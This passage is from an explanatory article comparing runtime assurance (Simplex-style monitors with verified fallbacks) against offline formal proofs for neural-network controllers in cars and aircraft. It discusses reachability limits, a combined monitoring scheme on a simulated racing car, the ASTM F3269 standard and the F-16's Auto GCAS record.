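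A proof over a finite horizon, such as seven seconds, guarantees nothing after that time. The designer can extend it indefinitely by showing that every state the system can reach at the end of the horizon lies in the original starting set, because the same proof then applies again. For a car that has to repeat the same turn, this means returning to a starting range that may be only 20 centimetres wide. Over-approximation enlarges the final set, so this test can fail even if the real car always returns to the range. Barrier certificates and theorem proving can remove the time limit, but the designer first has to find a suitable certificate or proof.

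An offline proof covers only one set of network weights, so retraining requires a new proof. Repeating a proof as long as Ivanov's after every update would be impractical for a controller that learns during operation. A manufacturer can avoid this by freezing the network before deployment.

### Why camera controllers are difficult

A camera controller's command depends on an image, which varies with shadows, reflections, dirt on the lens and the colour of the walls as well as the car's position. An offline verifier needs the set of all images that the camera could record from a set of positions, and nobody has a complete formula for that set.

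A simple box around the possible images also includes far too many impossible ones. Suppose a picture 66 pixels high contains a vertical edge between a black wall and a white one, and the edge may be in either of two neighbouring columns. Only two pictures are possible, but a box that contains both allows each of the 66 pixels between the two positions to be black or white independently, which gives 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. The network may respond badly to some that no camera could record in this scene. A star set can exclude most of these by linking the pixels, but building one still requires a description of how real images vary.

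Predicting the closed loop at run time raises the same problem, because the network's next command depends on an image that does not exist yet, so the Vanderbilt check held the steering command constant for one second.

The standard Simplex rule avoids the problem if the fallback does not use images. A camera controller is then no harder to guard than any other, as long as the module has another reliable way to measure the car's state and obstacle positions.

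### The two methods compared

The table compares a Simplex system that has a proved fallback with an offline proof of the network and plant together.

| | Runtime assurance | Offline proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must model | Plant, disturbances, fallback, measurement errors and delays | Plant, disturbances, sensors and the exact network |
| What the proof covers | Any untrusted controller, from any recoverable state, with no time limit | One network, from the stated starting states, usually up to a finite horizon |
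| When the cost falls | At design time and in every control period | At design time, and again after each retraining |
| What happens outside the assumptions | The fallback may act too late or fail, though it may still help | The network keeps driving and nothing overrides it |
| Whether it shows that the network is useful | No, this needs separate tests | Only if the specification includes a goal |

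Both methods need a correct model of the plant. If a designer uses the same wrong equations for both, they can fail together.

### Combined designs

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex system whose monitor uses known failures and thresholds from design-time testing and safety constraints from design-time verification. The paper treats run-time protection as a complement to offline methods, since work before deployment cannot anticipate everything in an open environment.

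A small network with an offline proof could also serve as the fallback for a larger one. It might keep a car moving where a simpler fallback would stop it. But the proof would have to cover every state in which the module might switch to the small network, and show that the car ends up somewhere it can stay safe. Ivanov's proofs would not be enough on their own, because they covered only a narrow starting range and seven seconds of driving. If both networks used the same lidar, a shiny wall could also cause errors in both at once.

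Lin and colleagues combined theorem proving with reachability in a simulated racing car. A neural network, trained to imitate a conventional path tracker, steered the car towards a series of waypoints. Two checks monitored each command:

- ModelPlex tested arithmetic conditions that a theorem prover had derived offline. A command that met them kept the next waypoint reachable at a suitable speed, with no time limit on the proof. These conditions did not cover the track's edges or obstacles.
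- The reachability program Flow* computed where the car could go in the near future and compared this with the edges and obstacles. Its model was more detailed, but its guarantee ended at the horizon.

If both checks passed, the car was in the "green zone". If only the waypoint check failed, it was in the "yellow zone", where the network kept control while the program searched for nearby commands that would satisfy both checks. If the reachability check failed, the car was in the "red zone", where a planner took over and steered towards the last safe state the program had stored.

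On an L-shaped track, the network drove well, but the waypoint check raised several alarms because its simple model left out effects such as wheel slip. The reachability check raised none, so the combined system avoided unnecessary interventions. On two other tracks, the network ran off the road on its own but stayed on it with the combined system.

The combination does not guarantee that the system will avoid every collision. The search for safe commands tries only a sample of commands and may find no safe one. The planner steers as close as it can to the stored state, but Lin and colleagues had not proved that it would always find a permissible path. Their system, like the Vanderbilt one, could therefore detect a danger too late to recover. They also assumed that the plant model was nearly accurate and did not use ModelPlex's ability to check it.

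### Practice in aviation

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of design, F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM first approved in 2017 and revised in 2021, mainly with unmanned aircraft in mind. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at design time that every component is reliable. ASTM says the 2021 revision lets manufacturers upgrade the untrusted component after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

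The standard defines where the protection works. For each fallback i, let D_RFi be the set of operating points where engineers have shown that it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor j, let D_Mj be the set where they have shown that it can detect misbehaviour. The system's coverage is

(D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

At least one fallback and one monitor must therefore work at every covered point. ASTM requires designers to use the system only within this coverage, because nothing limits the aircraft's behaviour outside it. The formula does not ensure that the monitor reacts early enough for the fallback to succeed. Under a separate requirement, designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

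The standard's main example is a system like Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers chose its switching time using a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the moment when starting a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground.

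The F-16 system also has deliberate gaps in its coverage. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

The U.S. Air Force reports that tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system, completed in 2010, included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and representative, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18 per cent. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The F-16 version is still being expanded and upgraded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen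 work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

Protection this effective would still not make every controller acceptable. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground, which would make them 50 times rarer. If a pilot would otherwise crash this way once in 500,000 flight hours, the system would reduce the rate to once in 25 million. With equally effective protection, a neural network that would otherwise crash once in ten hours would still crash once in 500. ASTM therefore tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.
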